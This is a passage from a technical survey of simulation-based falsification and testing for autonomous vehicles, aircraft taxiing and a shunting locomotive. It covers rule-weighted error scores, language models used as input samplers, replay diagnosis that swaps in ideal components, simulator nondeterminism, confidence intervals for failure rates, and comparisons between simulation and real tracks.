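*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) uses this ranking on a larger scale. It formalises 19 driving rules, from collision avoidance to passenger comfort, and gives each violated rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. The error value of a run is the sum of these weights. For a train with two rules, "never pass a stop signal" ranked above "make progress", the weights are 2 and 1. A parked train scores 1 and a train that passes a stop signal scores at least 2, so the parked train no longer looks perfect but still ranks above the dangerous one.

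The group wrote 200 scenarios of ordinary traffic and 27 near-accidents in Scenic. A language model turned California collision reports into Scenic programs for the near-accidents in about 30 seconds each, and most needed only small corrections by a person. Between 76.6% and 99.3% of the sampled runs broke at least one rule, depending on the scenario type and the driving program. A run counted as a violation even if the car only came too close to another vehicle. The programs under test were a rule-based planner and a driving policy learned by trial and error, so the results don't show how camera detectors perform.

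Other recent methods replace the system with a faster approximation. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulate a system with random inputs and train a neural network or a decision tree to predict its behavior. They search the approximation for a candidate failure, then test it in the original simulation. If the system does not fail there, they exclude the candidate and search again. The approximation saves time only if it is accurate near failures, which may be rare in the random runs used to train it.

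*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes FalsifyAI, a falsifier for systems whose controller is a neural network. An outer loop favours inputs that make the network behave in new ways, which helps keep the search from using all its runs near the first promising input. An inner loop changes each input slightly to lower the robustness value.

The most unusual sampler is a language model, used in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026). Its prompt contains the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of up to ten earlier runs, including the moment at which each run came closest to failing. The model then generates one new set of inputs. One requirement is that a car stay at or below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. A numerical method starts with no information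 about the ten numbers it controls, but the language model is given their names, some "throttle" and others "brake", and proposes full throttle and no brake. The car reaches 120.2, which violates the requirement with a robustness value of about −0.2.

With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements from a public competition, measured by how reliably and in how few simulations it found a counterexample. On six of them, it found one in the first simulation in all ten attempts. The names made a large difference on the speed requirement, where a smaller model needed 25.2 simulations on average when it saw only numbered inputs, and 1.4 when it also had the names and the requirement. The benchmarks are public and some are about ten years old, so they may have been in the models' training data. The comparison with and without names cannot rule this out,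 because the names would also help a model recognise a benchmark.

The language model did much worse where names gave little help. On one benchmark with a neural controller, it found a counterexample in only one of ten attempts, after 97 simulations. Uniform random sampling succeeded in all ten, after an average of 38.6 simulations. The language model also failed on two requirements about a car's gears. Gears take whole-number values, so the robustness value stays constant over large areas and then jumps, much as it does when a detector suddenly misses an obstacle.

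For the shunting train, a language model could sensibly suggest low sun, rain or a dirty lens. It would have less information for predicting failures peculiar to one network, such as one triggered by an orange car behind the cones. None of the 21 requirements involves an image detector, so the study offers no direct evidence for or against this. GPT-5 mini also takes about 82 seconds to choose inputs for one run of the car benchmark, which is worthwhile only if the simulation itself is slow.

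*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) deliberately leaves out the detector and feeds six kinds of false perception directly to a simulated car's control software. Like the always-wrong detector, this method can show which errors would be dangerous, but not whether a given network makes them.

| Work | System under test | Real image network in the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Dreossi and colleagues | emergency braking | yes |
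| Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues | steering around cones | yes |
| Fremont and colleagues | aircraft taxiing | yes |
| Chang and colleagues | two driving programs | no |
| Kundu and colleagues | control benchmarks | no |
| Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues | control benchmarks | no |
| *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* | car with injected errors | no |

The three studies with a real network are also the oldest. The newer falsifiers may well work with a detector, but these results do not show that they do.

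### When a search finds nothing

If a search ends without a counterexample, the system may be safe or the search may have missed one. In the language-model study, the model found no counterexamples for four of the 21 requirements in ten attempts of 100 simulations each, or 4,000 simulations in total. Counterexamples exist for all four, and another tool, FReaK, found them in every attempt, after an average of between 2.4 and 45.1 simulations.

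When a series of random runs finds no violations, engineers can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. They cannot do this with a guided search, because each run depends on the earlier ones and the settings no longer follow the distribution whose failure rate they want to know. Engineers who need both a search and a failure rate therefore need a separate set of random runs.

A sampler cannot find a failure that depends on a parameter it doesn't vary. VerifAI found the orange car because somebody had included the car's colour among the parameters. The search with AlexNet varied position, distance and brightness, so it could not have found a failure in rain. Fremont and colleagues originally included a tyre mark on the runway and removed it only after tests showed its effect was negligible, but most parameters that could be included are never tested this way.

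Dreossi and colleagues accept that for such systems "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". Some researchers have since tried to prove at least part of it. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) lets engineers state in Scenic what each component assumes and guarantees, then support some of these statements with tests and others with formal proofs. The combined argument records which parts rest on tests and which on proofs, so a claim about the detector that has only been tested is not treated as proven.

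*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) computes a set that contains every possible run from a range of starting states, for a system whose neural controller works from images. It replaces the camera with a second network that generates each image from the system's state. The resulting guarantee covers runs that nobody simulated, but only for the system with the artificial camera. The paper measures how closely the generated images match the real ones and leaves extending the guarantee to the real system for future work.

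## Tracing a failure to the detector, the checker or another part

When a search finds a simulation in which a train passes a stop signal, engineers know that the system can fail, but not what to repair. The fault may be in one of the train's parts or, if the train behaved correctly, in the test.

| Possible culprit | Fault that would explain the run | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| detector | missed the signal or reported the wrong type | its reports next to the true signal |
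| checker | rejected a correct report | the rejected reports |
| shield | permitted a step it should have blocked | the map and position it used |
| controller | braked too late or used an old record | its commands next to the reports it received |
| requirement | forbids normal operation | the order of events in the trace |
| oracle | measured the wrong quantity | the recorded positions |
| simulator | showed a picture that did not match the signal | the pictures |

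Many errors in a trace are harmless, as in Dreossi and colleagues' braking study. When engineers find an error, they therefore need to know whether the run would have ended differently without it.

### Replacing one part at a time

In diagnosis by substitution, engineers replay the failed run with one part replaced by an ideal version and everything else unchanged. If the violation disappears, the failure depended on that part's errors.

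An ideal part must do its own job perfectly without doing any other part's job. An ideal detector reports the true state of every visible signal. An ideal checker accepts every correct report and rejects every false one, but it does not add a signal that the detector missed. An ideal controller makes the best use of the reports it receives. If the controller could also read the true signal from the simulator, it would stop the train in every replay, and engineers would blame the controller for every failure.

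In a constructed example, a locomotive approaches a stop signal at 6 metres per second. Its brakes slow it at 0.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 6²/(2 × 0.6) = 30 metres to stop. The camera takes one picture per second, and the controller brakes fully the first time the checker accepts a report of a stop signal. The locomotive has no map and no shield.

| Distance to signal | YOLOv8 | Checker |
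|---|---|---|
| 50 m | finds nothing | has nothing to inspect |
| 44 m | finds nothing | has nothing to inspect |
| 38 m | finds nothing | has nothing to inspect |
| 32 m | reports Sh0 | rejects |
| 26 m | reports Sh0 | accepts |

Braking starts at 26 metres, so the train stops 4 metres past the signal. With an ideal detector, the checker would receive a correct report for every picture. Suppose the checker rejects the reports at 50 and 44 metres, where the sign is small, and accepts the one at 38 metres.

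| Part replaced | First accepted report | Where the train stops |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26 m | 4 m past the signal |
| detector | 38 m | 8 m before it |
| checker | 32 m | 2 m before it |
| controller | 26 m | 4 m past it |
| detector and checker | 50 m | 20 m before it |

In replays of this run, replacing either the detector or the checker removes the failure. The detector found the signal late and the checker added a delay of one picture, but neither delay alone would have caused the failure. Which part to repair depends on cost, on other failed runs and on the margin, which is only 2 metres with an ideal checker.

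The result also depends on what counts as ideal. The ideal controller in the table approaches at the same speed as the real one. A more cautious controller that approached at 5 metres per second would need only about 21 metres to stop, so it would stop in time even with the original reports.

The opposite pattern, where a failure disappears only when two parts are replaced together, is easier to miss. Suppose YOLOv8 finds nothing until 26 metres, and the checker would reject any report from further away. Replacing only the detector with an ideal one does not help, because the checker rejects its early reports, and replacing only the checker does not help because YOLOv8 still makes no early reports. The train stops in time only if both are replaced, so an engineer who tried only single replacements would wrongly conclude that neither part was at fault. With four parts (detector, checker, shield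 and controller), there are only 15 combinations to replace, so it is usually practical to try them all.

If the violation persists after every replacement, the requirement and the oracle are the most likely causes. Engineers can test them without a new simulation by applying a corrected rule to the recorded trace. For example, a signal that returned to stop after the train had properly passed it would violate a badly written invariant in every replay.

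Faults in the simulator are harder to separate from faults in the detector. If a misfiled photograph caused the failure, replacing the detector with an ideal one still removes the failure, because the ideal detector takes the true state from the model and ignores the photograph. Someone therefore has to check the photograph before attributing the failure to the detector.

Engineers can also repeat a failed test in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that runs driving tests in more than one simulator and prioritizes tests that have the same outcome in each. If a test fails in every simulator, a simulator fault is less likely to be the cause, though two simulators can share a mistake, such as modeling the rails as dry in every scene.

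### What a replay has to keep the same

A replay is informative only if nothing changes except the replaced part and its effects. Three things can easily change by accident.

Replacing the real detector with an ideal one may also change the program's random choices. These follow from a seed, a number that starts the random generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers. But fixing the seed may not be enough. KI-LOK's demonstrator picks a picture at random and then decides at random whether the yard changes. An ideal detector needs no picture, and if the program therefore skips that choice, every later choice uses the number one place earlier in the sequence, and the signal may change at a different moment. Engineers can prevent this by using separate seeds for the pictures and the yard, or by recording the yard's changes and replaying them.

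Recorded images remain valid only until the train moves differently than it did in the original run. In the constructed case, the ideal detector makes the train brake at 38 metres, so the image taken one second later should show the signal from more than 32 metres away. This mismatch does not matter if the controller keeps braking until the train stops. If later images could cause the controller to release the brakes, the simulator has to render new ones.

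If the ideal detector returns its results immediately, the replay removes YOLOv8's processing delay as well as its errors, which could change the outcome in a close case. The replay should therefore delay the ideal detector's results by as long as YOLOv8 took.

### Simulators that do not repeat themselves

A simulator may produce a different run even with the same seeds, images and delays. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) defines a deterministic process as one that always gives the same output for the same initial conditions and history of events. Many driving simulators use game engines, which are seldom deterministic in this sense because their developers designed them mainly for performance.

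One reason is that computers round numbers. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a simulator calculates several things in parallel, the order of the additions can vary, which can change the last digit of a vehicle's position. This difference may grow until one run ends in a collision and another does not. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names further causes for a robot with a neural controller, including message delays between programs and variations in how long the network takes to run.

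In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often this changes a verdict. They ran each randomly generated test ten times and called it unstable if it passed in some runs and failed in others. The table gives the rate of unstable tests for the least stable requirement in each setup.

| Simulator and driving program | Tests | Unstable tests |
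|---|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA with Pylot, which combines several networks | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser, a single network | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so the rate depends heavily on the scene and the requirement. There is little to vary on an empty road, and a shunting yard with one slow train may be closer to that case than to city traffic, but neither this study nor the next tested a railway simulator.

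In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a more recent driving program. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of violations varied between runs. This definition of instability is broader than Amini and colleagues', because it includes scenarios that failed in every run but had, for example, one collision in some runs and two in others. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were unstable, though the driver and scenarios were also different.

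Osikowicz and colleagues compared sensor readings and driving commands step by step to find where the runs diverged. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the difference appeared within the first three sensor readings. This suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scene, and fixing that could make many runs repeatable. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied much more than the number of red lights the car ran, but the red-light count may have been stable only because the car almost never ran one. The same stability may therefore not hold in tests of whether a train obeys signals.

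Replacing the detector with an ideal one can give a misleading diagnosis when results vary between repeats. If the original run fails in 60% of repeats, a single replay with an ideal detector has a 40% chance of passing even if the detector is irrelevant. Engineers should therefore repeat both versions. If the original fails in 6 of 10 repeats and the version with the ideal detector fails in none, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. Ten repeats are a sensible minimum, and Osikowicz and colleagues recommend that number for checking a simulator, with at least 30 scenarios. But a run that fails 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

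*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were unstable and were left out of the dataset. Discarding such tests can hide real problems, because the odd runs are mostly not simulator errors. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 unstable tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets vanished from under the car. In 28, the runs differed slightly but all looked normal. If a train passes a stop signal in two of ten nearly identical runs, engineers should investigate.

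Repeating tests also finds more failures. With Pylot, running each test once revealed 19 cases in which the car hit or nearly hit another vehicle, and taking the worst of ten runs revealed 66. With CARLA's built-in driver, the paper reports no such cases from single runs and 645 from the worst of ten. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the verdict on this requirement changed in only 66 of 1,000 tests.

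### Rules that describe many failures

A search may produce hundreds of failures, and diagnosing them one at a time is slow. If most of them share a condition such as low sun, engineers would rather find that condition than study each run.

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, derive such conditions automatically. They start with a Scenic program for a type of scene, for instance a car that illegally crosses a striped traffic island, and proceed as follows:

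1. Generate 950 scenes and record the settings of each, such as the time, the weather, and the other car's model, colour and position.
2. Draw each scene with the video game Grand Theft Auto V and run the detector, SqueezeDet, on the picture.
3. Label the picture correct or incorrect. The label is "correct" if the harmonic mean of precision and recall for that picture exceeds 0.8.
4. Search the settings for a short rule that predicts the label.
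5. Add the rule to the Scenic program, generate 500 new scenes and measure how often the detector fails on them.

For step 4, they tried two methods. The first, a decision tree, splits the scenes by one setting at a time, such as "distance below 11 metres", to separate pictures with correct results from those with incorrect ones. The second, anchors, starts from a single scene and looks for a few settings that, if kept fixed, make the same result very likely in similar scenes.

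For the traffic island, the best rule for failures was that the car is at most 8.84 metres away, its model is "Pranger", and its x coordinate on the game's map is at most −200.76. In Scenic, the distance and position become two constraints:

```
require (distance from ego.position to otherCar) <= 8.84
require otherCar.position.x < -200.76
```

Another line restricts the model. SqueezeDet failed on 34.7% of the scenes from the original program and on 87.2% of those from the new one. The 500 scenes were new, so the rule did not merely fit the old failures. The rule is also surprising, since one would expect a detector to do better with a nearby car. The best rule for success in the same scene type was consistent with this, with more correct results when the car was more than about 11 metres away.

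Rules for failure worked less well in a scene type where one car partly hid another, raising the failure rate only from 27.7% to 44.9%. Kim and colleagues suspect that the game was responsible, because it added pedestrians that the Scenic program did not specify, and SqueezeDet often reported them as cars. The game did not record these pedestrians among the settings, so no rule could include them.

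The rules also missed most failures. Their recall on the test scenes was very low, and in some cases zero, because a rule typically described only one cluster of failures. An engineer who excluded nearby Prangers from a test would still not have a safe detector. A rule does not establish a cause either. The x coordinate matters only at this spot on the map, where it is largely a proxy for distance, and the car model may be a proxy for size or shape. Engineers would have to vary one setting at a time to separate these possible causes.

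Kim and colleagues labelled single pictures, so their rules describe detector errors, not accidents. The same steps work for coupled runs if each run is labelled by whether it violated the requirement. For the locomotive, a rule might combine the sun's height with the train's speed, because a late detection is dangerous only if the train is moving too fast to stop in time.

### The taxiing study from failure to repair

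Fremont and colleagues took one system through the whole process, from failed runs to a repaired network. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the runway's centre line at all times. Since many test runs started further away than that, the group used the weaker version described earlier, which gives the aircraft 10 seconds to get that close:

F[0,10] G(c ≤ 1.5)

Here c is the distance from the centre line in metres. The Boeing researchers did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images they had used for training, so the testers could not target known gaps in the training data.

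To find out why the original network failed so many of the random runs, the group plotted the robustness value against each setting:

- Time of day had a strong effect. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- At about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, the aircraft veered off completely. The airport map shows another runway crossing there, and the crossing hides the centre line and edge markings.
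- Clouds helped at some hours and hurt at others. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better.

The effect of the clouds was puzzling because the runway is bright and easy to see on a clear afternoon. The group compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it, and that clouds make the shadow much fainter. They then applied diagnosis by substitution to the scene instead of a part of the system. They varied only the time of day under a clear sky, once with shadows and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

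Fremont and colleagues also replaced TaxiNet's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failed runs. Every run then met the requirement, so they concluded that the network's wrong estimates had caused all the failures. The controller works with perfect input, but one that averaged estimates over several images might have handled some of the errors, and the group did not report a replay with a different controller. The replacement also bypasses the camera, so it cannot show whether the network was badly trained or the image contained too little information. This matters most at the crossing, where the markings are hidden.

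To repair the network, the group trained new versions on the same number of images as the original, so any improvement came from the choice of images rather than their number.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| evenly spread scenes (Halton sequence) | 83% | 0.6% |
| extra scenes at the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

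With about 4,000 runs per network, the difference between 82% and 83% could be due to chance, but the improvement over the original is too large to be explained that way. Fremont and colleagues still consider a 14% failure rate far too high for a safety-critical system, and they note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

### Does retraining repair the fault?

A network retrained on counterexamples may have learned to handle the underlying condition, or only the specific images it was shown. The taxiing study contains evidence of both.

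The failures linked to time and weather appear to be repaired. The group tested the new networks on fresh runs rather than the old counterexamples, and performance was consistent throughout the day and across cloud types. However, most of this improvement came from training on a wide variety of scenes. The original training set probably had gaps, which broad coverage filled without targeting the failures.

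The problem at the crossing was much harder to fix. The network trained on evenly spread scenes still performed badly there. With added scenes from around the crossing, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centre line. Performance along the rest of the runway was also worse than with either of the two more general training sets. The number of images was fixed, so each extra image of the crossing replaced an image of something else.

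Fremont and colleagues also tried adding images without removing any. They took the network trained on random scenes, enlarged its training set by 20% and continued the training:

| Added images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| none | 82% |
| more random scenes | 85% |
| scenes like those in which the network failed | 82% |
| scenes at the crossing | 73% |

Images chosen because they resembled failures were less useful than random ones, and images of the crossing alone made the network considerably worse. The failure-like images came from a cross-entropy sampler that had placed about 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, so most of them also showed one place. Each result comes from a single training run, and repeating the runs might shift the figures by a few points, but a fall from 82% to 73% is a clear reason not to retrain on a narrow set of counterexamples.

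The training scenes and fresh test runs for the successful repair came from closely related Scenic programs for the same runway in the same simulator. The results therefore show that the repaired network handles new simulated mornings on that runway, but not that it would handle a different runway.

Engineers who retrain YOLOv8 because it misses stop signals in low sun could check the repair in three ways. They could keep some of the failed approaches out of the training set and test on those. They could test in low sun at a yard absent from the training images, to see whether the improvement carries over to a new place. And they could repeat runs that the old detector completed safely, to see whether retraining has caused new failures like those on the rest of TaxiNet's runway.

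## Reporting results and judging whether they hold outside the simulator

In KI-LOK's shunting experiment, 82.8% of runs were safe with the shield alone, 80.4% when the checker also inspected everything except stop signals, and 63.0% when it inspected every detection. Each figure comes from 500 random runs and would vary slightly if the experiment were repeated. More runs would reduce this variation, but not any error caused by differences between the simulated yard and a real one.

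### How precise 500 runs are

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with a result. For a share of runs, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If x of n runs were safe and p = x/n, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler formula p ± z·√(p(1−p)/n) fails at the extremes. For the trains that halted at phantom signals, with 500 safe runs out of 500, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the runs had proved an accident impossible.

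For the results of Gruteser and colleagues, the Wilson formula gives:

| Shield | Checker | Safe runs out of 500 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 500 | 99.2% to 100% |
| off | fully on | 316 | 58.9% to 67.3% |
| on | off | 414 | 79.2% to 85.9% |
| on | on except for stop signals | 402 | 76.7% to 83.6% |
| on | fully on | 315 | 58.7% to 67.1% |

With the shield on, the intervals for no checker and for the checker that skips stop signals overlap heavily. Intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is real, so it is better to examine the difference itself, which is 2.4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.45. The true difference could be anywhere from 2.4 points in favour of this checker to 7.2 points against it. Engineers would need about 4,100 runs of each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2.4 points. For the fully active checker,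 500 runs are plenty, because its interval ends 12 points below the start of the interval for the shield alone.

These intervals account only for random variation within the simulation. All the runs used images from the same collection, so extra runs would narrow the intervals without adding new views of a signal. If the videos show the yard only on overcast days, the intervals do not apply to sunny days.

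### Runs without an accident

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is plausible at 95% confidence. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.6%. The Wilson interval in the table extends to 0.8% because it splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends.

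Railway targets are far smaller and are expressed as rates per hour. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, assigns its highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, to functions whose tolerable rate of dangerous failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Gleirscher and colleagues used a less strict target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for their obstacle detector.

Suppose a shunting run takes six minutes. Then 500 runs without an accident add up to 50 hours, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/50 = 0.06 accidents per hour, 600,000 times the milder target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. To support that target, engineers would need 30 million simulated hours without an accident, which would take a thousand computers running in real time about 3.4 years. If a single accident occurred, they would need about 47 million hours, and a change to the detector could make all the earlier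 hours irrelevant.

Simulation can therefore reject a design much sooner than it can support one. The 86 dangerous runs out of 500 show that the shield alone is not enough, and reaching that conclusion does not require 30 million hours.

Engineers could find failures sooner by making half of all runs in low sun, but they would then have to correct the result. Suppose low sun accounts for 2% of operating time, 100 of 500 low-sun runs fail, and 1 of 500 other runs fails. The raw failure rate is 10.1%, while the corrected rate is

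0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 0.6%

The correction works because the engineers fixed the proportions in advance and picked scenes at random within each group. A directed search does neither, so engineers cannot weight its counterexamples this way. After a cross-entropy search, they can instead freeze the sampler's final distribution, draw a fresh batch from it, and weight each failure by the probability of its scene in operation divided by its probability under the frozen distribution. They need to know how often each kind of scene occurs in operation, which is often the hardest figure to obtain.

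### From the simulator to the railway

Someone who applies a simulated failure rate to a real locomotive relies on four premises:

1. The detector makes the same errors on the simulated pictures as on those a real camera would take.
2. The simulated train moves, brakes and reacts as the real one does.
3. Each kind of scene is about as common in the simulation as in operation.
4. The requirement describes what must not happen on the railway.

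A simulation can show that a particular accident is possible if the scene could occur, however rarely, and the pictures and motion are realistic in that one run. Concluding that the train is safe enough requires more, because all four premises have to hold in every kind of scene that could lead to an accident, including scenes that nobody thought of simulating.

KI-LOK's stills come from videos of a real track, so they contain real weeds, masts and glare, but their order is artificial, which affects whether misses occur close together. A rendered scene can show a continuous approach, but it contains only the objects that somebody modelled. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built and tested SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, they report that synthetic data particularly limits the validity of negative examples, meaning pictures without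 a pedestrian. KI-LOK's false stop signals came from photographs, and a rendered yard with less clutter might have triggered far fewer of them.

Engineers can test this premise by photographing real scenes, recreating them in the simulator and running the detector on both sets of images. Equal miss rates are not enough to confirm it. If the detector misses 20% of the photographs and 20% of the simulated images, but the misses occur in different scenes, a simulated failure is a poor predictor of where a real one will occur.

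Engineers can test whether the simulator reproduces a locomotive's motion by giving the real locomotive and its simulated copy the same braking command and comparing where they stop. They should repeat the test on wet rails and with different loads, because a simulator tuned to a light locomotive on dry rails may be wrong for a loaded train on wet ones.

The weakest premise in the shunting experiment is how often the yard changes. In each cycle, something in the yard changes with a probability of 25%, a figure Gruteser and colleagues justify only by saying that changes should be less frequent than train movements. The dangerous runs they inspected all depended on a signal returning to stop after the train had detected it. If this happens before one in a thousand real movements, the hazard is real but much rarer than in the simulation. A yard's signalling records could show how often it happens.

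The requirement is the only premise that engineers can examine without data from the railway. They can ask drivers and signallers whether each simulated violation would count as an incident, and whether any run that passed should have failed.

### A simulated accident on a test track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated runs with a real vehicle. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with a self-driving car. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a copy of it in a driving simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The requirement, G(dist > 2.5), was that the centres of the car and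 the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases violated the requirement. The group chose seven cases to repeat on the track: two that were unsafe in simulation (F), three that were safe but close to unsafe ones (M), and two whose neighbours were all safe (S). A motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road in front of a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program.

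| Case | Simulated minimum distance (m) | Minimum distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Both cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, in 5 of their 8 combined runs, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe on the track. If the simulator had no predictive value, there would be about a 1% chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs coming from the two cases that were unsafe in simulation. The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because the eight runs repeat only two cases.

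The samples are too small to give precise rates. For example, the 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 8 is 31% to 86%. The six unsafe runs out of 23 don't measure how often the car is unsafe, because the researchers deliberately included two unsafe cases among the seven they tested, while only one in fifty cases was unsafe in simulation. They also left out a set of unsafe cases with long starting delays because their equipment could not reproduce them well.

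The track runs also revealed a problem with the requirement, which uses the distance between centres. In the run with the collision, the centres were 2.06 metres apart, but in a run of F2 they came within 1.58 metres without a collision. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side only 0.95 metres, so the same distance can mean a collision at the front but a gap at the side. Fremont and colleagues plan to measure from surface to surface in future work.

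### Measuring the gap

A track run can differ from its simulation because the simulator is wrong or because the crew did not reproduce the case exactly. The platform could not start by itself after a set delay, so someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues worked out the actual timings of four track runs that had accurate position records, then simulated each run five more times with those timings.

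The Skorokhod distance measures the worst deviation between two timed paths, counting one metre or one second as 1. By this measure, the real path differed from its simulations by 5 to 11 on average, more than the 1 to 4 by which the five simulations differed from one another. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

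With a known limit on this gap, engineers could apply simulator results to the real system. If a real train always stops within 3 metres of its simulated stopping point, a simulated stop 4 metres before the signal guarantees a real stop at least 1 metre before it, but a train that stops 2 metres before the signal in simulation could pass it in reality. For the car, the safest of the seven chosen cases had a simulated margin of only 3.45 metres. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

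They also replayed the car's records to find the causes of the six unsafe track runs. They attribute four to planning, where Apollo switched between yielding to the pedestrian dummy and overtaking, and one to Apollo wrongly predicting where the dummy would walk. The sixth, the collision, was a perception failure in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. They give no causes for the simulated failures, so a simulated accident and its repetition on the track may have had different causes. Fixing only the simulated fault might then leave the real one in place.

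Track tests are labor-intensive. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one and another half day to complete around 25 runs. Directed search helps the crew choose the few cases worth running on the track.

The *Crazyflie Case Study*, from the HHU STUPS Group in Düsseldorf, which develops ProB, found a larger gap. It used a learned controller to explore an area with a small drone, with a formal model as the shield. The drone covered 93% of its mission on average in simulation, but only 55% in real flights. Of the 428 fields that the drone observed again in the real flights, 28 gave a result inconsistent with the earlier one. The shield reduced mission failures in simulation from 2.9% to zero, but the published results include no failure rate for real flights, so they do not show whether this benefit carried over. In this task, the drone measures distances to obstacles and has no image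 detector.

### What real software and hardware expose

Between a pure simulation and a test track, engineers can replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step. Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, describe four common set-ups:

| Set-up | Control software | Computer | Physical motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| model-in-the-loop | model | model | simulated |
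| software-in-the-loop | real | emulated | simulated |
| hardware-in-the-loop | real | real | simulated |
| real-physics-in-the-loop | real | real | real |

Engineers often assume that the set-up in each row reveals every fault revealed by the one above it, and more. Mandrioli and colleagues tested this on a Crazyflie, the drone type that the Düsseldorf group used. They put ten faults into its software, one at a time, and flew the same ten-second sequence in the last three set-ups. They left out the model-in-the-loop set-up because it could reproduce only four of the faults.

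| Fault | Software-in-the-loop | Hardware-in-the-loop | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| motor command rounded to zero; wrong starting position; inconsistent rotation data | found | found | found |
| error in updating the position estimate | not found | not found | not found |
| swapped bytes; swapped sensor axes | found | not found | found |
| two changes to the timing of the software | found | not found | flight normal |
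| wrong definition of a motor value | found | found | flight normal |
| clock running at 800 Hz in place of 1,000 Hz | not found | not found | found |

Eight faults showed up in the software-in-the-loop tests, six in real flight and four in the hardware-in-the-loop tests. The hardware-in-the-loop tests missed the swapped bytes because the researchers fed the simulated sensor values into the software after the faulty code. Special hardware connected to the drone's input pins would have avoided this.

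Neither simulated set-up revealed the slow clock, because the simulator advanced the drone's motion by the software's own clock. When that clock slowed down, so did the simulated world. A slow detector is similarly harmless in KI-LOK's demonstrator, because the train does not move while YOLOv8 processes a picture. Patelli and Mottola found a related problem in ArduPilot, a widely used drone autopilot. It can miss deadlines for critical functions such as its fail-safe, and simulations may not reveal this.

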